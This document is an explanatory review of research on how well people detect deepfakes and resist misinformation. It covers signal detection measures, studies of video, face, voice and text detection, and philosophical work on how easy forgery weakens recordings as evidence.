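# Human resilience to deepfakes and personalised misinformation

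## What does it take to resist false content, and how is it measured?

Human resilience to deepfakes and misinformation is ordinary people's ability to keep their beliefs accurate when some of what they see, hear and read is false. Researchers study it mainly through experiments in which volunteers sort real items from fake ones or give their opinions before and after reading a message. Interest has grown with generated media, meaning images, audio, video or text that an AI model produced wholly or partly. Many people worry that AI is eroding this ability, though they use "erosion" to mean several different things.

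*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a fraud in Martinez, California. One morning in May, Deborah Del Mastro answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She found out the truth when she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

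The cloned voice was a deepfake, which is generated or altered media that passes for a recording of a real person or event. The kidnapping story was misinformation, which here means false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Researchers disagree about whether intent matters. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 specialists in which 43% chose "false and misleading information" as the definition, while 30% added that people must spread it unintentionally. Many writers use "disinformation" for the deliberate kind. The call was also tailored, meaning that the message was fitted to one recipient, which can be done by using data about them or by answering what they say. The fraudsters used the voice most likely to move this listener. Microtargeting is the narrower practice of using stored data, such as age, party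 or personality, to choose or write a message.

These elements often occur separately. A genuine clip with a false caption is misinformation without a deepfake, and most fraud still seems to need no AI. In a Gallup survey that Arshad cites, 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, though that figure may be too low because victims do not always realise that a voice was synthetic.

### Four abilities

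Del Mastro might have escaped the fraud in several ways, each requiring a different ability. She might have heard or seen signs that a machine made the recording. She might also have judged whether the claim and its source were plausible, which doesn't depend on detecting flaws in the audio. An unknown number and a demand for a wire transfer are grounds for doubt, and calling the daughter's own phone would show whether the claim was true. People also need to resist persuasive arguments for false claims, sometimes under pressure and for hours. Finally, they need to know how reliable their own judgement is. A mother who knows that she cannot tell her daughter's voice from a good copy has a reason to check even when she feels certain.

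Someone can have one of these abilities and still fail because they lack another. In 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Arshad notes that the worker had at first suspected phishing, so he could judge what was plausible. He dropped the suspicion because the people on the call looked and sounded like his colleagues.

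Average performance may differ between the abilities too. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, a psychology review, argues that people are quite good at telling true information from false. Psychologists call this truth discernment, which means believing true claims more than false ones, not doubting everything. Spotting generated video looks harder. In one recent experiment, volunteers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

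That experiment, reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), is more informative about the last ability, self-knowledge. Researchers call this calibration, meaning how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. The 973 American adults who took part first guessed how many answers they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. Each then watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated, and rated their certainty after every clip. This let the researchers separate three kinds of overconfidence: expecting too high a score, ranking oneself too high against others, and feeling too certain of a single answer. Only the ranking was clearly inflated on average, by 12.8 percentile points. Expected scores and certainty were close to actual accuracy.

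The weakest quarter of volunteers got 45% of clips right and felt 62% certain, while the strongest quarter got 82% right and felt 67% certain. Part of this pattern is an artefact of the short test. Someone whose true accuracy is 62% will, by luck alone, usually score between 40% and 85% on 18 clips, so the bottom quarter must include many people who had a bad run and whose certainty was reasonable. The safer conclusion is that a person's certainty was a poor guide to how well they would do.

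### How people normally decide what to believe

People had defences against false content before deepfakes arrived. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for managing the risk that others will misinform them. Some of these concern the source. A reliable informant must have genuine information (competence) and intend to share it (benevolence). Others concern the content. Understanding a statement already brings related beliefs to mind, so the listener can notice a clash with little extra effort. If you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil, because medical training takes years.

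Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and is the opposite of blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together, but they also monitor each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

The main rival view is that people believe first and doubt later. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, volunteers read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Those distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that learning that a Monishna is not a star has no further implications for the volunteer. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", volunteers no longer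 accepted them automatically. The rival view also has a logical difficulty, because people who examine a message only when circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances.

This dispute affects how far the results of any online experiment apply to ordinary life. If people are vigilant only about things that matter to them, volunteers rating headlines they don't care about may look more gullible than they would be with their own money at stake. Experiments can also make people look less gullible than they are, because asking them to find fakes makes them more alert than they usually are while scrolling.

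The account also helps explain why a cloned voice works so well. People need to know who is speaking before they can judge the speaker's competence and benevolence, and the clone misleads them about who that is. Del Mastro had every reason to trust her daughter. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that listeners drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. They can't easily fall back on spotting the lie, because the research that Sperber and colleagues review found that detecting lies from behaviour is hard even for trained observers and even when the liars are three years old.

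The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has questioned the theory's basic tenets. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) replies that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. If he is right, better fakes could also do indirect damage by making lying more attractive, since hearers would be less likely to catch it.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

The percentage of fakes a viewer catches is a poor measure of skill by itself, because a viewer who calls everything fake catches 100%. Psychologists account for this with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version.

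Each clip gives the viewer some inner impression of how fake it seems. Impressions vary, so the fakes form one bell-shaped spread and the real clips another, and the two overlap. The viewer sets a threshold and answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. A hit is a fake that the viewer calls fake, and a false alarm is a real item that the viewer wrongly calls fake. From the rates of these two answers come two measures:

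d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.69 becomes about 0.5, and 0.84 becomes about 1. Proportions below 0.50 become negative, so 0.31 becomes about −0.5.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two spreads. It measures how well a person separates fake from real, whatever their general leaning, and is zero when they cannot tell the two apart. Response bias, written c, is that general leaning. It is zero when the threshold sits midway between the spreads, positive when the person leans towards "real", and negative when they lean towards "fake".

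To see why both are necessary, suppose a viewer judges equal numbers of fake and real clips, is warned about deepfakes, and then judges a second, equally difficult set.

| | Fakes flagged (hits) | Real clips flagged (false alarms) | All answers correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 69% | 31% | 69% | about 1 | 0 |
| After the warning | 84% | 50% | 67% | about 1 | about −0.5 |

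After the warning, the viewer catches 15 percentage points more of the fakes. (A percentage point, or pp, is the difference between two percentages; persuasion researchers also use it for a one-point move on an attitude scale from 0 to 100.) The viewer is no better at telling fakes from real clips, but has shifted the threshold for calling a clip fake and now judges half of the real clips to be fake. An experimenter who showed only fakes would not see those errors and would conclude that the warning had worked.

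Outside the laboratory, the warning would usually lead this viewer to reject more genuine clips for each extra fake caught, because most clips are real. If 100 clips in 10,000 are fake, the warning helps the viewer catch 15 more fakes but also leads them to reject 1,881 more genuine clips. That could be worthwhile when the stakes are high, as for a bank clerk checking a large transfer, but it almost certainly isn't for someone following the news.

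The measures separate skill from leaning cleanly only if both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a yes-or-no test cannot show whether this holds, though graded answers can. The sign of c also depends on which class counts as the signal. Fakes are the signal above, as they are for Xue and colleagues, whose volunteers had a d′ of 0.66 and a c of almost zero. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, treats real news as the signal, so a positive c in its results means a leaning towards "fake".

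Their paper shows what can be learned by separating sensitivity (d′) from threshold (c). They reanalysed two experiments on political headlines whose original authors had concluded that people fall for fake news more through lazy thinking than through partisan bias. Volunteers who did better on a test of reflective thinking did have a higher d′. In the pooled data they were also somewhat readier to dismiss any headline as fake. Partisanship had a separate effect on c. Volunteers were more inclined to reject headlines that went against their politics, whether true or false, and reflective thinkers did this as much as anyone. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, therefore count three factors in judgements of truth: sensitivity, the overall threshold, and "myside bias", the readier acceptance of whatever agrees with one's views.

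### Three meanings of erosion

Detection rates can fall for different reasons, which need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a parallel from industry, where quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, although the decline looks like failing eyesight or attention. Remedies that work for response bias would not help if the inspectors had lost sensitivity.

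With deepfakes, the simplest possibility is that the fakes become harder to detect while people stay the same. To establish this, researchers need to show comparable people the output of older and newer generators, ideally reusing the same old fakes over the years. If d′ drops for the new material and holds steady for the old, the media have changed. However, c can rise even when a viewer's threshold stays the same, because the midpoint from which it is measured shifts as fakes improve. If the viewer from the example, before the warning, saw better fakes, hits might fall from 69% to 50% while false alarms stayed at 31%. Sensitivity would halve to about 0.5, and c would rise to about 0.25, as if the viewer had become more credulous. The false-alarm rate on real clips is therefore the better check on whether people themselves have changed.

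A second meaning is that people lose skill because a machine judges for them. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool, and deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice after the tool takes over. People can offload a task without losing the skill, as someone does who uses a calculator and can still add. To show deskilling, researchers need to test the same people before and after a period of AI help, both times without the tool, and compare them with a group that never had it. A single survey in which heavy AI users score worse would not be enough, since people with weaker judgement may rely on the tool more.

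People may also grow more suspicious without growing more accurate. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguish fake from genuine items, would stay flat while they mistook more genuine items for fakes. Researchers who test people only on fakes cannot detect this and may mistake it for improvement. General suspicion also increases the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake because people know that fakes exist.

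### Is resilience a skill?

Much public discussion assumes that it is. Imagining the Digital Future's *Epistemic Vigilance*, a collection of expert essays, starts by asking which capacities people "must cultivate", and its summary calls on humans to hone their scepticism. The essays are opinion, and the advice is ambiguous because, as the invented example shows, honing scepticism could mean a higher d′ or merely a lower c.

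If resilience is a skill, researchers should find that some people do reliably better than others on repeated tests, that practice raises d′, and that the gain lasts and carries over to fakes from a generator not used in training. If the newest fakes leave no visible traces, practice in looking for traces won't help people detect them. People could still get better at judging claims, for instance through prebunking (also called inoculation), which means warning them about a misleading technique, often with a weakened example, before they meet it. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue for matching each remedy to the factor that causes people's errors.

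Some of what looks like personal skill at resisting false content may come from people's surroundings. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill*, compared countries and found that people in those with a freer press were better at telling true pro-Russia claims from false ones. Countries differ in many other ways, so this does not establish that press freedom is the cause, but it is hard to explain if the skill is purely individual. Other protections don't depend on this skill. A provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file, shows where the file came from and how it was edited, and can help people judge it when they can't do so by looking. Hyun advises families to agree on a code word in advance and ask for it when a relative calls in distress.

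## How well can people tell generated media from real media?

For some years the standard answer was that people do little better than chance. Much of the support for this came from *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with an uncertainty range of 48.9% to 62.1%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The uncertainty range for every figure included 50%, so the reviewers concluded that detection was at chance level. The audio figure is especially uncertain because it rests on only eight results, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out, and its range runs from 38% to 83%.

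Average accuracy can be near 50% even when people aren't always guessing, because some fakes may be obvious while others fool almost everybody. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and found that accuracy varied widely, depending partly on the quality of the fake and the viewer's familiarity with its subject. They also found the studies hard to compare because researchers measured performance in different ways.

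*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covers only still images of faces. Across 36 studies with 13,197 participants, accuracy averaged 56.1%. This is almost the same as the 2024 figure but, unlike that figure, was reliably above chance. People judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Results again differed a lot between studies, so the average is less useful than knowing which fakes people miss and how often.

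### DF26: old and new fakes in front of the same viewers

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. An AI model described each scene from four frames, and the researchers gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Three of the generators also made videos starting from the first frame of the real clip. This produced 2,420 fakes that matched real clips in setting and framing, so a clip's subject matter did not indicate whether it was fake.

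The viewers were volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session they judged 30 clips without knowing how many were fake. The clips came from DF26 and two collections that rely on older methods, such as swapping a face or animating a portrait, with five real and five fake clips from each. All the clips were silent and cut to five seconds, and viewers could replay each one up to ten times. An estimated 118 people took part in 232 sessions. The researchers did not record identities, so they estimated the number of people from the timing.

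The d′ and c values in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Collection | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| CelebDF++ (older methods) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 (older methods) | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 | 0.04 |

Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of fakes fake but only 24.0% of real clips, whereas guessing would have produced equal rates. Their sensitivity (d′) was z(0.526) − z(0.240), or 0.07 + 0.71, which is about 0.77. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes 52.6% as barely above chance and in its subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The viewers' d′ was over 40% lower than on CelebDF++, but close to the 0.66 that Xue and colleagues found with fakes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney.

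Viewers called real clips fake about as often in all three collections, so the higher c for DF26 comes from better fakes rather than more trusting viewers.

Even 0.77 is an average over very different generators. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% from Alibaba's Wan 2.6, which is as good as their record on the older fakes, but only 47.5% from Google's Veo 3.1. The hardest clips to detect were those that LTX 2.3, an open model from Lightricks, generated from a real first frame. Viewers flagged 25.2% of these as fake, against 24.0% of real clips, so d′ was about 0.04. The 25.2% figure is based on 107 judgements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 34%. Viewers may have had some slight ability to tell these clips from real footage, but for practical purposes they could not.

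Some fakes in the older collections were also hard to spot. Viewers caught only 20 of 46 fakes made with the face-swapping program InSwapper and 20 of 48 made with another, HifiFace. This may be because a face swap leaves most of a genuine video unchanged.

### What the detectors found in the same clips

Shykula and colleagues also used DF26 to test nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on the older CelebDF++ collection, but only between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26. One fell from 94.3% to 49.8%.

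If impressions of real and fake clips form equally wide bell curves, the students' d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%, roughly the same as the best detector's. However, the students and the detectors struggled with different clips. Three of the detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% on the LTX clips that viewers could not separate from real footage, so those clips contain traces of their origin that people cannot see.

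Much of the detectors' failure came from out-of-date training, but how much retraining helped depended on the new data used. The researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on kinds of scene it had not been trained on. Its scores for Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 all rose to at least 93%, although its score for another commercial generator, Kling 3.0, did not improve. Retraining on LTX 2.3 clips instead lowered its average score across generators from 76.0% to 72.3%.

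### Newer does not always mean harder

An October 2026 experiment on faces points in the opposite direction from DF26. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*) recruited 524 adults online and assigned each to one of five image generators. Participants judged whether each of ten single faces was real or fake, and picked the real face in each of ten pairs. The scores below combine the experiment's two groups and were measured before any training, which later raised most of them.

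| Generator | Year | Correct, one face at a time | Correct, real and fake side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

People did better with pairs, as signal detection theory predicts whenever someone can compare two impressions, so the reference photograph need not bring out any extra skill. For GPT-5, the single-face score implies about 87% on pairs, close to the 85% that participants achieved.

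Guo and colleagues attribute the order of the generators to the kind of flaw each one leaves. They had catalogued the flaws in 100 images from each. More than half of the GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion images looked too perfect, like idealised portraits, which an untrained viewer can notice at a glance. None of the images from the three older generators had this look. Their flaws were local, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merged into skin, and some of the odd skin textures in StyleGAN3 faces became clear only under magnification.

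The choice of real photographs may also have helped StyleGAN2. The model makes only faces, and its standard version was trained on a collection called Flickr-Faces-HQ, which is also where Guo and colleagues got their real faces. StyleGAN2 had therefore been trained to imitate the same kind of picture that participants compared its images with, whereas the GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion images were generated from written descriptions of a portrait. In a feed full of retouched portraits, the polished look might be less useful for spotting fakes.

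The experiment included no generator from Google or Midjourney and nothing released after August 2025. Fakes from a generator that drops the idealised look could easily be harder to spot than those from any of the five tested. The results suggest that a generator's release date is a poor guide to how hard its fakes are to spot, but they don't show that fakes are becoming easier to detect.

Video results support this. Grok Imagine ranked highest of the seven DF26 generators on a public leaderboard for video quality, yet viewers identified its clips as generated more often than those of any other generator. People seem able to prefer a clip without being more likely to believe that a camera recorded it.

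Whether a video is generated from an image or from text also affects how easily people detect it, but the evidence conflicts on which is harder to catch. In DF26, starting from a real frame made the fakes harder to catch for two of the three generators that worked both ways. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found the reverse with 87 viewers, who caught 79% of clips generated from an image and only 43% of those generated from text. But the image-based clips came from an early LTX model and the text-based clips from Veo 3, with six clips of each, so the generators could explain the difference. DF26 is the better test because it compares the two methods within the same generator.

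Runway, which sells video generators, also started from real frames when it tested its Gen-4.5 model. In Runway's *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, 1,043 people judged 20 five-second clips each and were right 57.1% of the time, which implies a d′ of about 0.36. The company reports that over 90% of them "could not reliably distinguish" its output from real video, because only 9.5% got at least 15 clips right. This count is misleading, because about 8% would reach 15 by luck even if every participant had the same true accuracy of 57.1%. The result is what one would expect if nearly everybody had a slight ability, and it doesn't show that a tenth of people are especially good at the task. Runway also has an interest in its videos looking real, although the low accuracy is in line with results for DF26's harder generators.

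### Crisis footage and the best fakes

Average detection rates may understate the problem, since a forger can make many clips and publish the best one. The largest recent video study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much this matters. It used 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Nine generators continued the scene from each clip's first frame, producing about 16,000 fakes. Twenty reviewers labelled the clips as real, generated or uncertain, with three reviewers per clip.

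The reviewers labelled fake clips as generated in 60.3% of judgements and real clips as generated in 22.8%. If "uncertain" counts as not labelling a clip generated, d′ is about 1.0. Detection again varied widely by generator. Reviewers flagged 75.8% of clips from OmniWeaving, an open model, but only 45.1% from Kling and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0, both commercial. For each of the twenty reviewers, clips from commercial generators were harder to detect on average. In DF26, viewers caught clips from commercial generators more often than clips from open ones, though the commercial generators in that study had worked only from text.

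All three reviewers called 1,080 of the fakes real. Luck could explain many of these, since about 625 clips would get three such verdicts if every fake had the average chance of passing. Liang and colleagues then showed the 1,080 clips to two more reviewers, who both called 633 of them (59%) real. Luck alone would give about 11%, so some clips are consistently convincing. The 633 made up about 4% of all the fakes, so someone who generated 25 clips could expect one to fool five careful reviewers. Most of the 633 came from commercial generators, and half came from Kling and Seedance 2.0 combined.

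Unlike typical viewers, these reviewers were looking for fakes throughout. They also had far more practice than most people get, since the study's design implies that each judged well over 2,000 clips.

Seven conventional detectors also did badly here, averaging between 43.9% and 57.3% AUROC, depending on the generator. The researchers then compressed the videos, shrank them, lowered their frame rate and added a news badge, to imitate what happens when people share them. After these changes, five set-ups using AI models specially trained to spot generated video detected 1.4% of fakes, down from 46.0%.

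### Voices

Voice clones often sound like the person they imitate. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took a clone and the original speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure is probably more important in a call like the one Del Mastro received.

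In the largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated an online game from 2021 in which people hear a clip, call it real or fake and then learn the answer. The 2021 round had 472 players and 13 speech systems, while the new one had 1,768 players and 138 systems. Players caught 72.9% of the fakes in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026, but the share of real recordings they judged correctly fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

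An analysis using signal detection theory suggests that listeners have become both worse at hearing the marks of synthesis and more sceptical, whereas Müller and Choong infer that only their scepticism has changed. Sensitivity fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, but players also became readier to answer "fake", which kept the number of fakes they caught almost level. If they had called real recordings fake only as often as in 2021, they would have caught about 62% of the fakes at the lower sensitivity.

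Players had the most trouble detecting speech from the newest and most accessible systems. They detected 61.3% of clips from commercial services, compared with about 75% from an older family of speech models. Difficult systems appeared in the game more often than easy ones, so its averages don't reflect a random sample of synthetic speech.

Two smaller experiments came closer to real conditions. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had people judge whether the openings of scam calls were read by humans or AI voices, using the same scripts for both. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, and they were often fairly confident when wrong. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices reproduced. But the experiment had only 22 participants, two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the result may reflect those four voices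 more than scam calls in general.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, added background noise to recordings and asked 47 listeners to mark any stretch that sounded artificial. The listeners marked less than half of the speech in the fully synthetic recordings, which the researchers call below chance. As with DF26, the result should be compared with how often listeners marked genuine speech, not with half. Their ratings of how the voices sounded did differ between synthetic and genuine speech, so they may have picked up a difference that their markings did not reflect.

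### Text

Text seems to give most readers almost no clues about whether AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a study of suspicion in online book reviews, summarises the earlier experiments. Across six of them, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a self-description, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. For poems, accuracy was 46.6%, and readers rated the AI's poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty.

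People who use language models for writing every day are one clear exception. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), they identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away. Text from current models therefore still has recognisable patterns, at least when nobody has tried to disguise them. It is less certain that daily use teaches people to notice these patterns, because people with a good ear for prose may be more likely to take up the tools.

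### Age, and knowing one's own limits

Older adults tend to do worse, though not in every study. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, showed 80 faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2, to 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89. Both groups rated the fakes as more real than the photographs, and the older group did so more strongly. One explanation is that generators produce rather average faces, which feel familiar and are easy to process. The researchers had also discarded fakes with obvious flaws and replaced every background with plain grey, which removed many clues that viewers might have used.

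Other experiments had partly similar results. In Guo and colleagues' study, participants under 25 were the most accurate before training. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (2025) reports that middle-aged and older adults were less able to identify AI speech, and that hearing loss did not explain the difference. People who were good at hearing emotion in a voice were also better at identifying AI speech.

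Müller and Choong, by contrast, found no meaningful age trend, but they compared only people aged 18 to 49, which leaves out older adults. Washburn and colleagues note that studies of deepfake video show no consistent link with age either, though few were designed to look for one. They also cite a survey in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain part of the age gap, and that part would shrink as deepfakes become better known.

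People may not have a general ability to detect fakes. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 172 people aged 18 to 30 judged both faces and cloned voices. They did better than chance on both, but the study found no evidence that people who were good at one were good at the other. Each test had 40 items, which is noisy enough to hide a weak link, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

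People tended to be more confident in their judgments of faces when those judgments were right, but their confidence about voices did not indicate whether they were right, so feeling certain that a caller is genuine is little reason to believe it.

The video study by Xue and colleagues shows who is most likely to misjudge their own ability. Older volunteers did worse than younger ones but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. Frequent users of generative AI, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about it, did better than others, but their self-ratings were higher by even more.

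Volunteers who were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified leaned towards calling clips human-made. They were also more willing to share clips, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of overconfidence. These are correlations, and the answers may have influenced one another because volunteers judged each clip, rated their confidence and rated their willingness to share it in succession.

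### Have the fakes changed, or the people?

DF26 is good evidence that some recent fakes are harder to detect. The same viewers judged old and new material in the same session, so the drop in d′ from 1.35 to 0.77 cannot come from a decline in the viewers' ability. The older collections mostly alter faces in existing footage, while DF26 contains whole invented scenes, so part of the drop may reflect this change in how fakes are made.

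It is much harder to say whether people have changed, because none of these studies followed the same individuals over several years. Müller and Choong come closest, having used the same game five years apart, but the players were mostly or entirely different people and the fakes were largely new. The 2026 players' lower sensitivity could be due to better synthetic speech alone.

Researchers have used faces generated by StyleGAN2 for years, which allows a rough check on whether people have become worse at spotting old fakes. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which untrained viewers performed at or near chance on these faces. In their own study, untrained viewers scored 57%. This gives no sign of a decline, but the evidence is weak because the pictures and participants differed.

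In all of these results, people knew they were looking for fakes, and usually half the items were fake. Someone scrolling through a feed will probably miss more, but they may also have sound, a caption, a named source and time to check, none of which the DF26 viewers had. Viewers can rely only on those other clues with LTX 2.3, because looking harder would hardly have helped.

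## Does the spread of fakes make people doubt what is true?

Some extra doubt is reasonable, because recordings are weaker evidence once they are easy to forge. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) illustrates the argument with Fallis's comparison to snakes. A coral snake's colouring is a sign that it is venomous. The sign is less reliable where harmless king snakes with similar colouring also live, although nothing about coral snakes has changed. Similarly, a genuine video becomes weaker evidence when convincing fakes of such scenes are common.

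Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much weaker:

odds after the video = odds before × (chance of such a video if the event happened ÷ chance of one if it did not)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe, which is odds of 1 to 4. A video of the bribe has a 50% chance of appearing if the bribe happened and a 1% chance if it didn't. Seeing the video should therefore multiply the odds by 50, to 50 to 4, and make the viewer about 93% sure. If easy forgery raises the 1% to 10%, the video should multiply the odds by only 5, to 5 to 4, and make the viewer only about 56% sure.

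| Chance of such a video if the event did not happen | Belief after the video, starting from 1% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 93% | 98% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 96% |
| 10% | 5% | 56% | 83% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The risk of forgery slightly weakens the case for believing a video of something that was likely anyway, but greatly weakens it for a video of something surprising, as the videos that matter in a scandal often are. The source also matters, because the left-hand column gives the chance that a fake of this event would reach this viewer through this source, and a newsroom can keep that chance low by checking its footage. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply to Fallis that deepfakes could produce more false positives and still be a negligible threat. That is true if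 the increase is small. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, lowers the viewer's belief from 93% to 86%.

Harris argues that fakes can weaken knowledge even if none exist, because a viewer who has good reason to expect them has weaker grounds for trusting a genuine video. He also points out that people who hesitate to believe what they see online avoid some errors but miss things that are true.

### Recordings and honesty

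Videos may also matter to people who never watch them. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings have helped to keep testimony honest, a function she calls the epistemic backstop. Sometimes they expose a lie, as in 1974, when a tape from the Oval Office showed that Richard Nixon had known about the Watergate cover-up. More often, in her view, they deter lies and carelessness, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it.

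Rini worries less about people believing deepfakes than about what she calls backstop crises, public disputes in which somebody can plausibly reject a recording as fake. After enough of these, she expects people to trust recordings no more than paintings, which are only as reliable as whoever made them. People would then have less reason to tell the truth. The argument resembles Sperber's claim that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant, but adds that the chance of being contradicted by a recording also helps keep speakers honest.

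Rini considers the objection that people have known for generations that photographs can be altered, yet still mostly trust one another's word. She replies in part that video with sound feels more like real experience. She also points out that a forger with a generator can respond to doubts about one video by making another. Someone who doubts a video can normally ask for a second one, and in the example above, two independent videos, each with a ratio of 5, would have a combined ratio of 25 and raise belief from 20% to 86%. But the second video adds very little if the same forger could easily have made both.

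The weakest part of Rini's argument is its starting point, that people have lied less about public events since recording became common. She suspects this is true but supports it with examples, not measurements. The experiments on doubt don't test it either, because they measure only whether people discount genuine reports and recordings.

### When crying "fake" works

People do reject genuine footage. In late 2018, opponents of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, claimed that a video of him was machine-generated. He had suffered a stroke and had not appeared in public for months. Rini notes that the video now seems to have been genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) mention two cases from 2021 in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. Some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the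 2020 election was a deepfake. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

A liar's dividend, in the strict sense, requires somebody to benefit by denying evidence they know is genuine, so none of these qualifies. Such denials can fail. In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese official, of sexual harassment and released a recording. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but he soon had to resign.

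In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals in which a politician, by then out of office, had said something offensive. Some read a report and others watched a video containing the same words. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or called the story fake. One version of this claim stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, while the other blamed political opponents.

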